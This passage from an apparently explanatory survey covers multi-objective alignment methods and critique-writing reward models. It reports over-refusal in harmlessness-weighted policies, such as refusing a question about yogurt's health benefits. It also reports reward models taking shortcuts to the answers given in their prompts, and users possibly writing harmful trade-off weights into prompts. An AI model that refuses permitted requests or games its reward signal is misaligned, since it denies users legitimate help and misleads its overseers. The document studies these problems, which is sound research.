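### Mixing policies instead of rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* argues against combining rewards at all, because the goals then compete within one update and the policy ends up worse at each. Its method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any goal. PRISM combines these policies only when generating text.

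At each token, every policy gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. With two goals, PRISM calculates:

combined logit = a × helpful logit + b × safe logit − γ × negative logit

The weights must satisfy a + b − γ = 1. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, and the model is generating the first word of a response. If "Sure" has logits of 2, −1 and 1 under the helpful, safe and negative policies, its combined logit is 0.6. If "Sorry" has logits of −1, 2 and 0, its combined logit is 0.4, so "Sure" is slightly more likely. Swapping a and b would make "Sorry" more likely without retraining.

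PRISM's policies all share one model because separate copies would take too much memory. Each policy has its own prefix, a short set of learned numbers added to the input. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix, but training each positive policy also updates the shared model, where the positive policies' gradients can still interfere with each other. The formula follows from the exact solution for a weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty for failing on any goal. In theory, PRISM therefore has the same target policy as a method that combines the rewards this way, so any advantage has to come from how it learns.

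The table compares its helpfulness and safety results on Qwen2.5-3B with those of GRPO, using the sum or product of the rewards, and GDPO, which normalises each reward separately.

| Method | Alpaca: helpful | Alpaca: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum | 3.03 | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.03 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
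| GRPO, product | 3.02 | 3.48 | 3.02 | 4.03 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95 | 3.44 | 3.03 | 4.02 | 4.79 | 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 | 3.65 | 3.14 | 4.15 | 4.86 | 6.36 |

PRISM scored highest on every measure, but by at most 0.16 points. The other three methods scored nearly the same as each other, which suggests that the formula for combining rewards hardly mattered in this experiment.

PRISM had a larger lead on science questions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, it scored 62.7 overall, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Most of that gap came from following the required answer format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, PRISM followed the format 81% of the time, compared with 28% for the best of the other methods, but their accuracy was much closer, at 33.0% and 30.8%. With Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM's overall lead shrank to 0.6 points.

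On tool use, PRISM and GDPO were almost equal on one measure of accuracy, at 36.2% and 36.4%, and PRISM led by 1.3 points on another. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered PRISM's 36.2% to 34.4%, and removing the negative policy lowered it to 34.8%, so both parts seem to contribute. PRISM also takes more compute to use, because with two goals it has to run three versions of the model for every token, even after training.

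### Could well-chosen fixed weights do as well?

Researchers have for years proposed methods like MGDA for training one model on several tasks, and others have questioned whether they help. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French in the training data from 10% to 90%, which works like changing a fixed weight, and compared the results with MGDA and four similar methods. All five reached only points on the front that fixed weights had already traced. When Romanian replaced Chinese, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 beat every such method.

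Xin and colleagues attribute many published gains to poorly tuned baselines. In their tests, searching only a few learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore seem better, even over several seeds, because the old one had a bad learning rate.

Calculating separate gradients also slowed training from about 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A model four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved the whole front. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) similarly found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation to prevent overfitting, matched or beat more complex methods in tests that included both reinforcement learning and learning from labelled examples.

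The objection may not fully apply to helpfulness and harmlessness. French and Chinese compete for a model's capacity, but a better French translation does not make a Chinese one wrong. When a request is dangerous, helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict within a single response.

Tests on language models give mixed results. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) used DPO to train two small models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. GPT-4o compared their responses with the best ones in the dataset, and the score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

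| DPO training | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| One preference, from the total of all four ratings | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal fixed weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| MGDA with gradients divided by length, as in GAPO | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

GAPO's rule did no better than equal weights. MGDA-Decoupled, which bases its weights on each gradient divided by that goal's loss, did slightly better than both. Keeping the goals separate with equal weights also beat a single preference, but by only 0.2 points on Gemma and 2.2 on Qwen.

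Lu and Jiang compared nine methods, and for one task they also varied the fixed weights. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write helpful, concise responses that followed precise instructions. They measured helpfulness only by length, up to 150 words, so the test is about conflicting goals in general.

| Method | Helpful | Follows instructions | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
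| Fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |

As Xin and colleagues would predict, the second set of fixed weights nearly matched MGDA on length and conciseness, and followed instructions better. In the mathematics task, however, equal weights were the only method that sacrificed one goal on Qwen3-1.7B, with accuracy falling 20 percentage points from its peak. Lu and Jiang did not report other fixed weights for that model, so a better choice might have avoided the drop.

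He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, proposed an alternative that needs less computation. It replaces the gradient calculation with a simple formula, and they reported that it consistently beat other methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Lu and Jiang's experiments cast doubt on this method, because two of their models failed to learn the mathematics task when trained with it.

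Two studies compared gradient methods with several fixed weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues compared weighted sums of the rewards with a version of GAPO that multiplies each rescaled gradient by a chosen weight. GAPO was generally better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Weighting the gradients removes GAPO's guarantee that both goals improve. In the two-parameter example, a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness would lower harmlessness.

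RACO's results are the best evidence against the objection, because its front was generally better than the one from five fixed weights. But Chen and colleagues also tuned c, a setting the weighted sum lacks, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8 for different groups of models. A stronger test would search as widely over learning rates for the weighted sum, since Xin and colleagues found that apparent gains often disappeared after such a search.

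## Can one training run serve many different trade-offs?

A policy trained with fixed weights learns a single balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. To make the policy more or less cautious, a developer has to change the weights and train again. Finding a suitable balance can take many runs, since a small change in the weights sometimes changes the policy a lot. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, used 1,477 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train a 7-billion-parameter model with five different weightings.

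Researchers have tried to reduce the compute needed to serve many trade-offs by averaging finished policies, making each training run more efficient, stating the desired balance in the prompt, and weighting the objectives while the model generates text.

### Measuring a whole front

Researchers usually compare these methods by hypervolume, which scores a whole set of trade-offs. With two goals, each model's scores and a fixed reference point mark opposite corners of a rectangle, and hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover.

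Suppose a method produces two models, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.9), and the reference point is (0, 0). The rectangles overlap, so the overlap has to come off once:

hypervolume = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48

A third model at (0.3, 0.2) would add nothing, because both of the others beat it on both goals.

The result depends on the reference point. A rival method with one balanced model at (0.65, 0.7) covers 0.455, slightly less than the pair. If the reference point moves to (0.2, 0.2), the single model covers 0.225 and the pair only 0.18, so the ranking reverses. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same scores and reference point. The measure also counts models that no developer would release, such as one that is extremely helpful but quite harmful.

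### Averaging trained policies

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy per goal and combine them afterwards:

1. Start from one fine-tuned model and run RLHF separately for each reward.
2. Choose a weight λ, and set every parameter to λ times its value in the helpful policy plus (1 − λ) times its value in the harmless one.
3. Try several values of λ on held-out prompts and keep the one that best suits the user.

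Only the first step involves training, so two training runs can produce any number of intermediate models. Each is an ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than the originals.

There is no general reason why averaging parameters should work, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its parameters. In a tiny network that multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another, the settings (4, 1) and (1, 4) both multiply the input by 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies it by 6.25. Averaging changes the output much less when the settings are close together. The settings (2, 2) and (2.2, 1.8) multiply the input by 4 and 3.96, and their average multiplies it by 3.99.

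Averaging should therefore work when the policies have the same starting point and fine-tuning has not moved them far apart. It fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that an averaged policy scores at least as high on every reward as the average of the original policies' scores. The second is that the averaged policies together form the Pareto front. They proved that both hold approximately for a simplified kind of reward, but the evidence for real language models is experimental.

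When they summarised text with LLaMA-7B, averaging did about as well as separate runs on weighted sums. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower was better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and separate runs scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The reward models in their chatbot experiment all judged whether an answer was adequate, so they did not test helpfulness against harmlessness.

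Yang and colleagues tested helpfulness against harmlessness and found that a separate training run for each trade-off consistently beat averaging policies. Strongly conflicting goals may make the policies too different for averaging to work well. Averaging still reduced compute from 1,477 GPU hours to 623, and it was competitive with Safe RLHF when Liang and colleagues compared the two methods.

### A cheaper run for each trade-off

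*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which replaces reinforcement learning with a form of DPO but still needs one training run per weighting. The developer trains a reward model for harmlessness, then trains the policy on pairs labelled for helpfulness, using the harmlessness scores as a margin in the DPO loss.

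Let h be the helpfulness reward, s the harmlessness reward and w the weight on helpfulness, so the total reward is R = w × h + (1 − w) × s. The loss follows in four steps:

1. Taking logarithms of RLHF's exact solution gives R = β × log(π / π₀) + a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt.
2. Rearranging the total reward gives h = (R − (1 − w) × s) / w.
3. Subtracting h for response B from h for response A cancels the constant. Write G for log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)). Then h(A) − h(B) = (β / w) × G − ((1 − w) / w) × (s(A) − s(B)).
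4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of this difference is the probability that a labeller finds A more helpful. If the labeller chose A, the loss is:

loss = −log sigmoid( (β / w) × G − ((1 − w) / w) × (s(A) − s(B)) )

With all the weight on helpfulness, the margin disappears and this is ordinary DPO.

Suppose response A explains how to break through a lock and response B recommends a locksmith. 73% of labellers find A more helpful, which corresponds to a helpfulness gap of 1, and the harmlessness model scores A 2 points below B. With β and w both at 0.5, the expression inside the sigmoid is G + 2. Before training, G is zero, so the formula predicts that 88% of labellers would pick A. This is higher than the actual 73%, so training lowers G until G + 2 equals 1. G is then −1, and the policy ends up favouring B even though most labellers found A more helpful.

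| Weight on helpfulness | Final value of G | Probability of A relative to B, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary DPO) | 2.0 | 7.4 times higher |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 times higher |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.7 times lower |

These values match those from the exact solution for the weighted sum, so in theory MODPO and reinforcement learning reach the same policy. The formula divides by w, the weight on helpfulness, so it is undefined when w is zero.

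Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly risky questions with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. MODPO's front was at least as good as the one from reinforcement learning, and better than those from averaging two DPO policies or mixing two DPO losses. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy that explores freely soon learns to refuse. The evaluation used reward models and versions of GPT, with no human ratings.

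Each model took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. The developer can reuse the harmlessness model for every weighting, but six weightings still need six runs and six stored policies.

### Stating the trade-off in the prompt

A single policy can cover many trade-offs if its prompt says which one to make. Yang and colleagues introduced a method of this kind that uses only supervised fine-tuning. The prompt contains target scores instead of weights:

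1. Score every response in a dataset with each reward model. Add the scores to the prompt, and train the model to produce the response that earned them. Bad responses are useful too, because they teach the model what a low score means.
2. Ask the model for new responses with the highest possible score on every goal but one. Discard those that fall below a threshold on all goals, and train again on the rest. This step is needed because few of the original responses score highly on both goals.
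3. When someone uses the model, convert their weights into target scores.

With two goals, any goal with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score in the data as its target. Below 0.5, the target falls linearly with the weight, reaching the lowest score at a weight of 0. If scores run from −2 to 2 and the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the targets are 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness.

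The whole process took 153 GPU hours, about a tenth of what the five reinforcement learning runs took, and produced a better front. But the training and test scores came from the same reward models. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) later scored responses with reward models that had not been used in training. By those scores, the front from Rewards-in-Context fell well inside the fronts from reinforcement learning.

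Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, puts the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains the policy with PPO on the matching weighted sum of rewards. The developer has to choose which weights to train on. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it made the policy respond almost identically at every weighting.

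An average over all weightings can also hide a failure. If 10% of the weightings are difficult, a policy that gains 0.1 points on the other 90% and loses 0.1 on the difficult ones still improves its average by 0.08. MAESTRO therefore chooses the weights adversarially. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that add up to one, and changes the distribution during training:

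1. Draw eight sets of weights, add each to a prompt, and generate a response.
2. Rank the responses on each goal and combine the ranks using the weights. Shift the distribution towards weights that produced low scores.
3. Draw new weights from the shifted distribution, generate 64 responses, and update the policy.

A low score does not always mean the policy could do better. If two goals conflict badly, even the best policy will score poorly at some weightings, and MAESTRO may spend training time on those weightings for little gain.

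The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails. All figures except GPU hours are averages over five seeds. Bone Soups averages policies that were each trained on a mixture of rewards. Panacea builds the reward weights into the network's layers and draws them from a fixed distribution. The last column gives each method's weighted reward at the weighting where it performed worst.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Worst weighted reward |
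|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

Separate PPO runs for eleven weightings took 102 GPU hours, or about 9 each, so MAESTRO covered the whole range with roughly the compute of one ordinary run. Its front matched or beat the one from the separate runs. It also had the best front on HH-RLHF and stayed ahead on BeaverTails with the unfamiliar reward models. Choosing the weights adversarially was only part of the reason. On HH-RLHF, this improved the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness only modestly over the best fixed distribution, though it improved the trade-off between humour and helpfulness much more.

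On HH-RLHF, policies weighted towards harmlessness also clearly over-refused, declining questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while one not used in training penalised them. Every method over-refused, not just MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails a cleaner test because refusal is usually the right response to its prompts. But in their example from that dataset, a user asks which animals can be hunted for fun. With equal weights, the policy lists some and recommends checking local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses, although hunting can be legal.

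The two reward models rank a pair of responses the same way only 26% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the trade-off along these fronts may therefore come from a harmlessness model that gives refusals higher scores, as in the Python process example, rather than from a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Applying the weights during generation

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, leave the policy unchanged and steer it while it writes. An ordinary reward model scores only finished responses, so it gives poor guidance about the next word. GenARM uses a reward model with the form of a language model, whose score for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for each token. The developer trains one such model per goal on preference pairs, and combines them with the original model at every token:

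chance of next token ∝ original × helpful^a × harmless^b

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4. The helpful reward model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmless one gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With a at 1 and b at 0, "Sure" has an 86% chance. With both at 0.5, the two words are equally likely, and with a at 0 and b at 1, "Sure" has a 14% chance. The user can change a and b from one response to the next.

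On Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM achieved a better front for helpfulness and harmlessness than averaging, and about the same front as separate reinforcement learning runs. The 7-billion-parameter reward models could also steer a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, which Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to train. GenARM reduces training but adds computation during generation, because every token requires a pass through the original model and each reward model. PRISM, which also combines models token by token, has the same drawback.

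Another option is to generate several responses and pick the one that scores best for the user's preferred goal. A policy trained on a weighted sum is badly suited to this because its responses may all be similar compromises. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, illustrate this with responses that lie on a scale y from 0 to 1:

reward 1 = 1 − y², reward 2 = 1 − (1 − y)²

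The best policy for an equally weighted sum of the two rewards always answers 0.5 and earns 0.75 on each. A policy that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability earns only 0.5 on average. But if it generates four responses and the user picks the best for one of the rewards, at least one is ideal with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, so the average reward is about 0.94. The method trains a policy for its score after this selection, which encourages it to vary its responses.

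The same pattern appeared with Alpaca-7B trained on HH-RLHF. When the policy gave a single response, it did no better than a policy trained on a weighted sum. When it generated four and a reward model picked one, it achieved a better Pareto front. The benefit therefore depends on generating four responses each time. Varied responses are also riskier without selection, because some will favour helpfulness at the expense of safety.

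### Accepting a temporary loss

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, try to improve the front itself, but they still use one run per weighting. They argue that methods which avoid gradient conflict can stop too early, because a policy may have to get worse at one goal for a while before it can reach a better balance. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), reduces the penalty for getting worse at one goal when the policy improves at the others.

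PLC calculates a separate advantage for each goal at every token. With two goals, if one advantage is negative and the other is a positive number S, it multiplies the negative one by:

m = 2 × sigmoid(−S / τ)

Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, with equal weights. A weighted sum gives −0.5, so training would make the token less likely. With τ at 0.05, m is almost zero, so the harmlessness term nearly disappears and the result is about 0.5, which makes the token more likely. In a test on humour and helpfulness, values of τ this low worked best.

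With a low τ and two goals, PLC therefore encourages almost any token that is better than expected on either goal, however bad it is on the other. This could reinforce both harmful answers and needless refusals. Tan and colleagues expect the leniency to fade as training settles, but acknowledge that it could last a long time when training is noisy.

Their results do not show such damage on average. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on HH-RLHF with equal weights, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated the responses.

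| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 4.03 | 8.33 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 4.41 | 8.56 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 |

For humour and helpfulness on BeaverTails, PLC's hypervolume was about 32% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context. MAESTRO's lead over Rewards-in-Context on the same pair of goals was 95%, but the base models differed, so comparing the percentages does not show whether PLC or MAESTRO is better.

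### Who should set the weights?

Rame and colleagues object to fixing one trade-off before training because it leaves the decision to engineers and hides it from everyone else. If people can see the whole front first, they can make a better-informed choice. But Rame and colleagues warn that personalised models could reinforce users' biases, and they support personalisation only within limits.

Safety is poorly suited to personal choice because the harm often falls on someone else. If a user turns down harmlessness to get instructions for a burglary, the victim is the one harmed. A provider could reasonably let users adjust humour or length, which mainly affect the users themselves, and let them ask for more caution, but it has little reason to let anonymous users ask for less. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could write harmful target scores into the prompt, so they recommend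 additional checks and filters.

How a method receives its trade-off weights affects how easily a provider can control them. Rewarded Soups and GenARM take the weights as numbers outside the conversation, so users can't change them by typing. MAESTRO takes them as a line of ordinary text. A provider could write that line itself and hide it from users, but a policy trained to obey such lines might also obey one that a user adds.

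A minimum weight on safety does not put a limit on harm either, so a provider would have to measure the model's harm at each setting and offer only the settings where it is acceptably low. Most of those settings would favour harmlessness, and in that range the policies trained on HH-RLHF refused harmless questions. A high hypervolume would be little evidence of quality there.

For safety, adjustable weights may be more useful to developers than to users. After one training run, a developer could measure both harm and over-refusal at dozens of settings, then release the model with one setting fixed.

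## How is a reward model trained to write critiques?

Multi-objective methods change how developers use scores, while critique-based reward models change how those scores are produced.

Suppose a user asks how to remove mould from bathroom tiles. One response recommends diluted bleach and gives clear steps, but does not tell the user to open a window or warn against mixing bleach with other cleaners, which can release toxic gas. To score this response accurately, a reward model has to detect these omissions and weigh how much they matter.

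A scalar reward model has to judge a response in one pass. Its reward head, the small layer that outputs the score, replaces the layer that predicts the next word. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) argue in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that this limits the model because it can no longer write out its reasoning. It can't list a response's faults before weighing them, or spend more computation on a difficult case. Scoring the same response again also adds no information, because the model gives the same number.

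A critique-based reward model writes a critique before scoring a response, and each word becomes input for what follows, so the model can use the critique to work out the score. The obstacle to training such a model is a lack of written critiques, because preference datasets record which response people chose but seldom why. Training methods differ mainly in where they get these critiques.

### Critiques from outside

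The simplest recipe keeps the scalar reward model and gives it another model's critique to read. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, started with 5,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two responses. They had a language model assess each response for qualities such as following instructions, truthfulness and helpfulness, and attached the assessment to the end of the response. If people preferred A to B, the loss is:

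loss = −log sigmoid( r(A with its critique) − r(B with its critique) − m )

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a margin, m, which is larger when the annotator had a strong preference. When the scores differ by 1.5, the loss is 0.20 without a margin and 0.47 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push them further apart.

In this set-up, the reward model does not learn to write critiques itself, so the same outside critic must also assess every new response before the reward model can score it. But the method needs fewer human labels. Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs.

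People can also write the critiques. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used human critiques for models that accept images and video. More than 50 annotators scored responses for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, wrote down their reasons, and ranked the responses overall. They spent over eight minutes on average on each question that needed a long answer. Their notes were accurate but too short to make good training examples, so GPT-4o was told to expand them without adding new claims.

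The reward model trained on these notes has two heads on one network. A critique head writes the assessment, and a scoring head reads the question, response and assessment and outputs a number. Each has its own loss, where c(A) is the critique of response A:

critique loss = −(sum of the log-probabilities of the critique's tokens)

score loss = −log sigmoid( r(A, c(A)) − r(B, c(B)) )

Training minimises the sum of the two losses. During training, the scoring head is given only the expanded human critiques, because the model's own early critiques are unreliable. After training, there are no human critiques, so the head uses the model's. On a test of 170 pairs, the reward model chose correctly 85% of the time with its own critiques and 93% with human ones. Some of that gap must come from the human critiques being better, but some may come from training the head on human critiques and then using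 it with the model's.

Annotators scored helpfulness and ethics separately, but the score loss uses only their overall rankings. The reward model can therefore discuss both goals in its critiques, while its score reflects a single overall preference.

### A teacher's critiques, then the model's own

Critique-out-Loud, or CLoud, avoids the switch by changing the critiques partway through training:

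1. A large teacher model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes a critique of each response. Developers fine-tune a smaller model to reproduce these critiques, using the critique loss.
2. The fine-tuned model writes new critiques of the same responses, and these replace the teacher's.
3. Developers add a reward head and train the whole model on the new critiques, with loss = score loss + λ × critique loss.

The critique loss in the last step keeps the model from losing its ability to write critiques and from overfitting to the scores. The best value of λ was 1.25 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.75 for one with 70 billion.

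Step 2 matters because the teacher writes better critiques than the student. A teacher would probably mention the missing gas warning in the mould answer, so a reward head trained on such critiques could learn to treat a response as safe whenever the critique mentions no danger. The student will sometimes overlook a danger, and the head would then score the response too highly. A head trained on the student's own critiques can learn how much weight to give them and when to rely on the response itself. When Ankner and colleagues left out step 2, average accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 3.0 for the larger one.

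The student also learns from the teacher what to comment on. The teacher's prompt covered whether a response was helpful, relevant and concise, and whether it left out anything important, but did not mention harm. A CLoud model might still point out the missing warning, but as an omission rather than a danger to the user.

### Using human labels to select critiques

A developer whose own model is already among the strongest may have no better teacher to copy. For that situation, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, propose Critic-RM, which takes its critiques from the model it is about to train and uses human labels to select them:

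1. Prompt the model to write several critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. Average the scores for each response. Keep the pair only if the response that people preferred has the higher average.
3. Improve the remaining critiques, either by having the model merge them into summaries or by having it rate them and keeping the best.
4. Train the model to write the selected critiques and to score responses with a new reward head.

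If the preferred response gets scores of 7, 6 and 8 and the other gets 5, 8 and 6, the averages are 7.0 and 6.3, so the pair stays. These scores are used only to filter pairs. The finished reward model takes its score from the reward head.

The last step has to reconcile two different needs. Writing improves with several passes over varied critiques, but reward models tend to overfit if they see the same preferences more than once. Critic-RM therefore changes the balance during training:

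loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × score loss

λ stays at 1 until the final pass over the data, so the model at first learns only to write. During the final pass λ falls steadily and the score loss takes over.

The filter in step 2 may remove some of the most useful pairs. Suppose people preferred a cautious answer about mould because it warned of toxic gas, but the model gave a more detailed answer about bleach a higher average score. Critic-RM would drop the pair, even though it shows where the model balances helpfulness and safety differently from people. The training data included safety comparisons from the Safe RLHF team, so such conflicts could well have arisen.

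### Rewarding the verdict

Reinforcement learning can train the critiques without anyone judging their quality. The developer treats the reward model as a policy that reads two responses, writes an assessment and names a winner. The model receives a reward of +1 if the winner matches the preference label and −1 if not.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses this reward with GRPO and no example critiques, and starts from models that had already learned to reason at length. GRPO samples several assessments of the same pair. If five out of seven name the right winner, each of those gets an advantage of 0.63 and each of the other two gets −1.58. Training then makes every word of the successful assessments somewhat more likely, including any bad arguments in them.

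A pairwise reward model only picks the better response, while a pointwise one, such as CLoud or Critic-RM, scores each response separately. Training a policy with PPO or GRPO requires a score for each response. A developer can turn pairwise verdicts into scores by counting how many comparisons each response wins, but covering every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons. A pairwise verdict also can't show that both responses are dangerous, so it can't be used to enforce a limit on harm.

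*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model trained to produce written critiques and pointwise scores in one piece of text. The model first writes principles, which are the criteria that matter for the question. It then critiques each response against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It can evaluate one or more responses at once.

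Writing principles is not enough by itself. When the team asked GPT-4o to write its own before scoring, accuracy barely changed. It rose when they kept only principles that had led to correct scores, which suggested that a model could learn to write good ones. Training has two phases:

1. Sample three assessments of each set of responses from an existing model. Discard the wrong ones, and discard the whole set if all three are right, because it is too easy. Fine-tune on the rest.
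2. Train with GRPO. An assessment earns +1 if it gives the best response a strictly higher score than every other, and −1 otherwise.

For some of the fine-tuning data, the team put the right answer in the prompt. The model sometimes took shortcuts to that answer in its critiques, which is one reason to add the second phase. That phase needed a fairly strong KL penalty because, with a weaker one, the reward model tended to collapse on a few categories of test question, including harmlessness, while favouring others.

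### How RM-R1 writes a rubric

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, also reward only the verdict, but their prompt prescribes how the model should reach it. The reward model first sorts the question into one of two types. For mathematics, programming and other questions that need careful reasoning, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. For conversation, including questions about safety, it goes through these steps:

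1. Write a rubric, which is a list of criteria suited to the question.
2. Give each criterion a percentage weight, and justify the choice.
3. Compare the two responses on the criteria, quoting or summarising them as evidence.
4. Name the winner.

In one published example, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 put 40% of the weight on accuracy, 30% on comprehensiveness, 20% on clarity and 10% on helpfulness. It chose a shorter list with explanations over a bare list of eleven symptoms, which it rejected partly for inaccuracy. A version trained by reinforcement learning alone gave no weight to accuracy and chose the bare list.

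Chen and colleagues present this as evidence of better judgment, and the second rubric is certainly more sensible. But the assessment also dismissed vision loss as atypical, although sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. The model receives the +1 reward for picking the correct winner, even if its argument contains a factual mistake.

RM-R1 learned to write better rubrics through a short phase of imitation before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote example assessments for just under 9,000 pairs. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being shown the correct one. The team noticed that Claude's assessments considered safety, whereas o3's tended to favour helpfulness at the expense of safety. Because o3 was shown the correct verdicts, its own should match the labels, but its bias could still affect the criteria and reasons that RM-R1 learned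 to copy.

Researchers have since tried to extend such models to agents, which take many steps to finish a task. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes this area as under-explored.

### Averaging over several critiques

Critiques vary from one sample to the next, so a developer can collect several and combine the results. For CLoud this means sampling N critiques of a response, scoring the response with each one, and taking the mean:

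score = [ r(A, c₁) + r(A, c₂) + … + r(A, c_N) ] / N

If one critique overlooks the toxic gas and the others mention it, the mean reduces the effect of the mistake.

Averaging helped CLoud only slightly. With up to 16 critiques per response, accuracy rose by at most 0.7 percentage points on reasoning questions, and not at all on most others. Even on reasoning, accuracy improved consistently only for responses of one or two sentences. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging made their reward model slightly worse, because the sample occasionally included an inaccurate critique.

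DeepSeek-GRM gained more. It adds up the scores from each sample, which also gives finer distinctions, since two responses that both score 7 in one assessment will often have different totals after eight. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model, from the same 27-billion-parameter base as DeepSeek-GRM, to predict whether an assessment was correct, and counted only the half of the assessments that it rated highest. The table shows average results on several tests of reward models. The CLoud figures come from Liu and colleagues' reproduction of the method.

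| Reward model | 1 assessment | 8 assessments | 32 assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best half only | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

The best results came from a system in which the helper, a scalar reward model that writes no text, selects which written assessments to use.

### Does the critique weigh the goals separately?

Call the bleach answer to the mould question A. Response B recommends soap, water and an open window, and suggests a professional for anything worse. It is safer, but less likely to remove the mould. A reward model might write this invented critique of A:

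> The answer is useful, with clear steps that would remove the mould. Its one serious omission is that it does not mention ventilation or warn against mixing bleach with other cleaners, which can release toxic gas.

In CLoud, Critic-RM and MM-RLHF, the reward head would turn the question, response and critique into a number, such as 0.8, with no stated rule connecting a phrase like "one serious omission" to that number. DeepSeek-GRM would write the score as text, perhaps 7 out of 10. RM-R1 would compare responses A and B and choose the better one.

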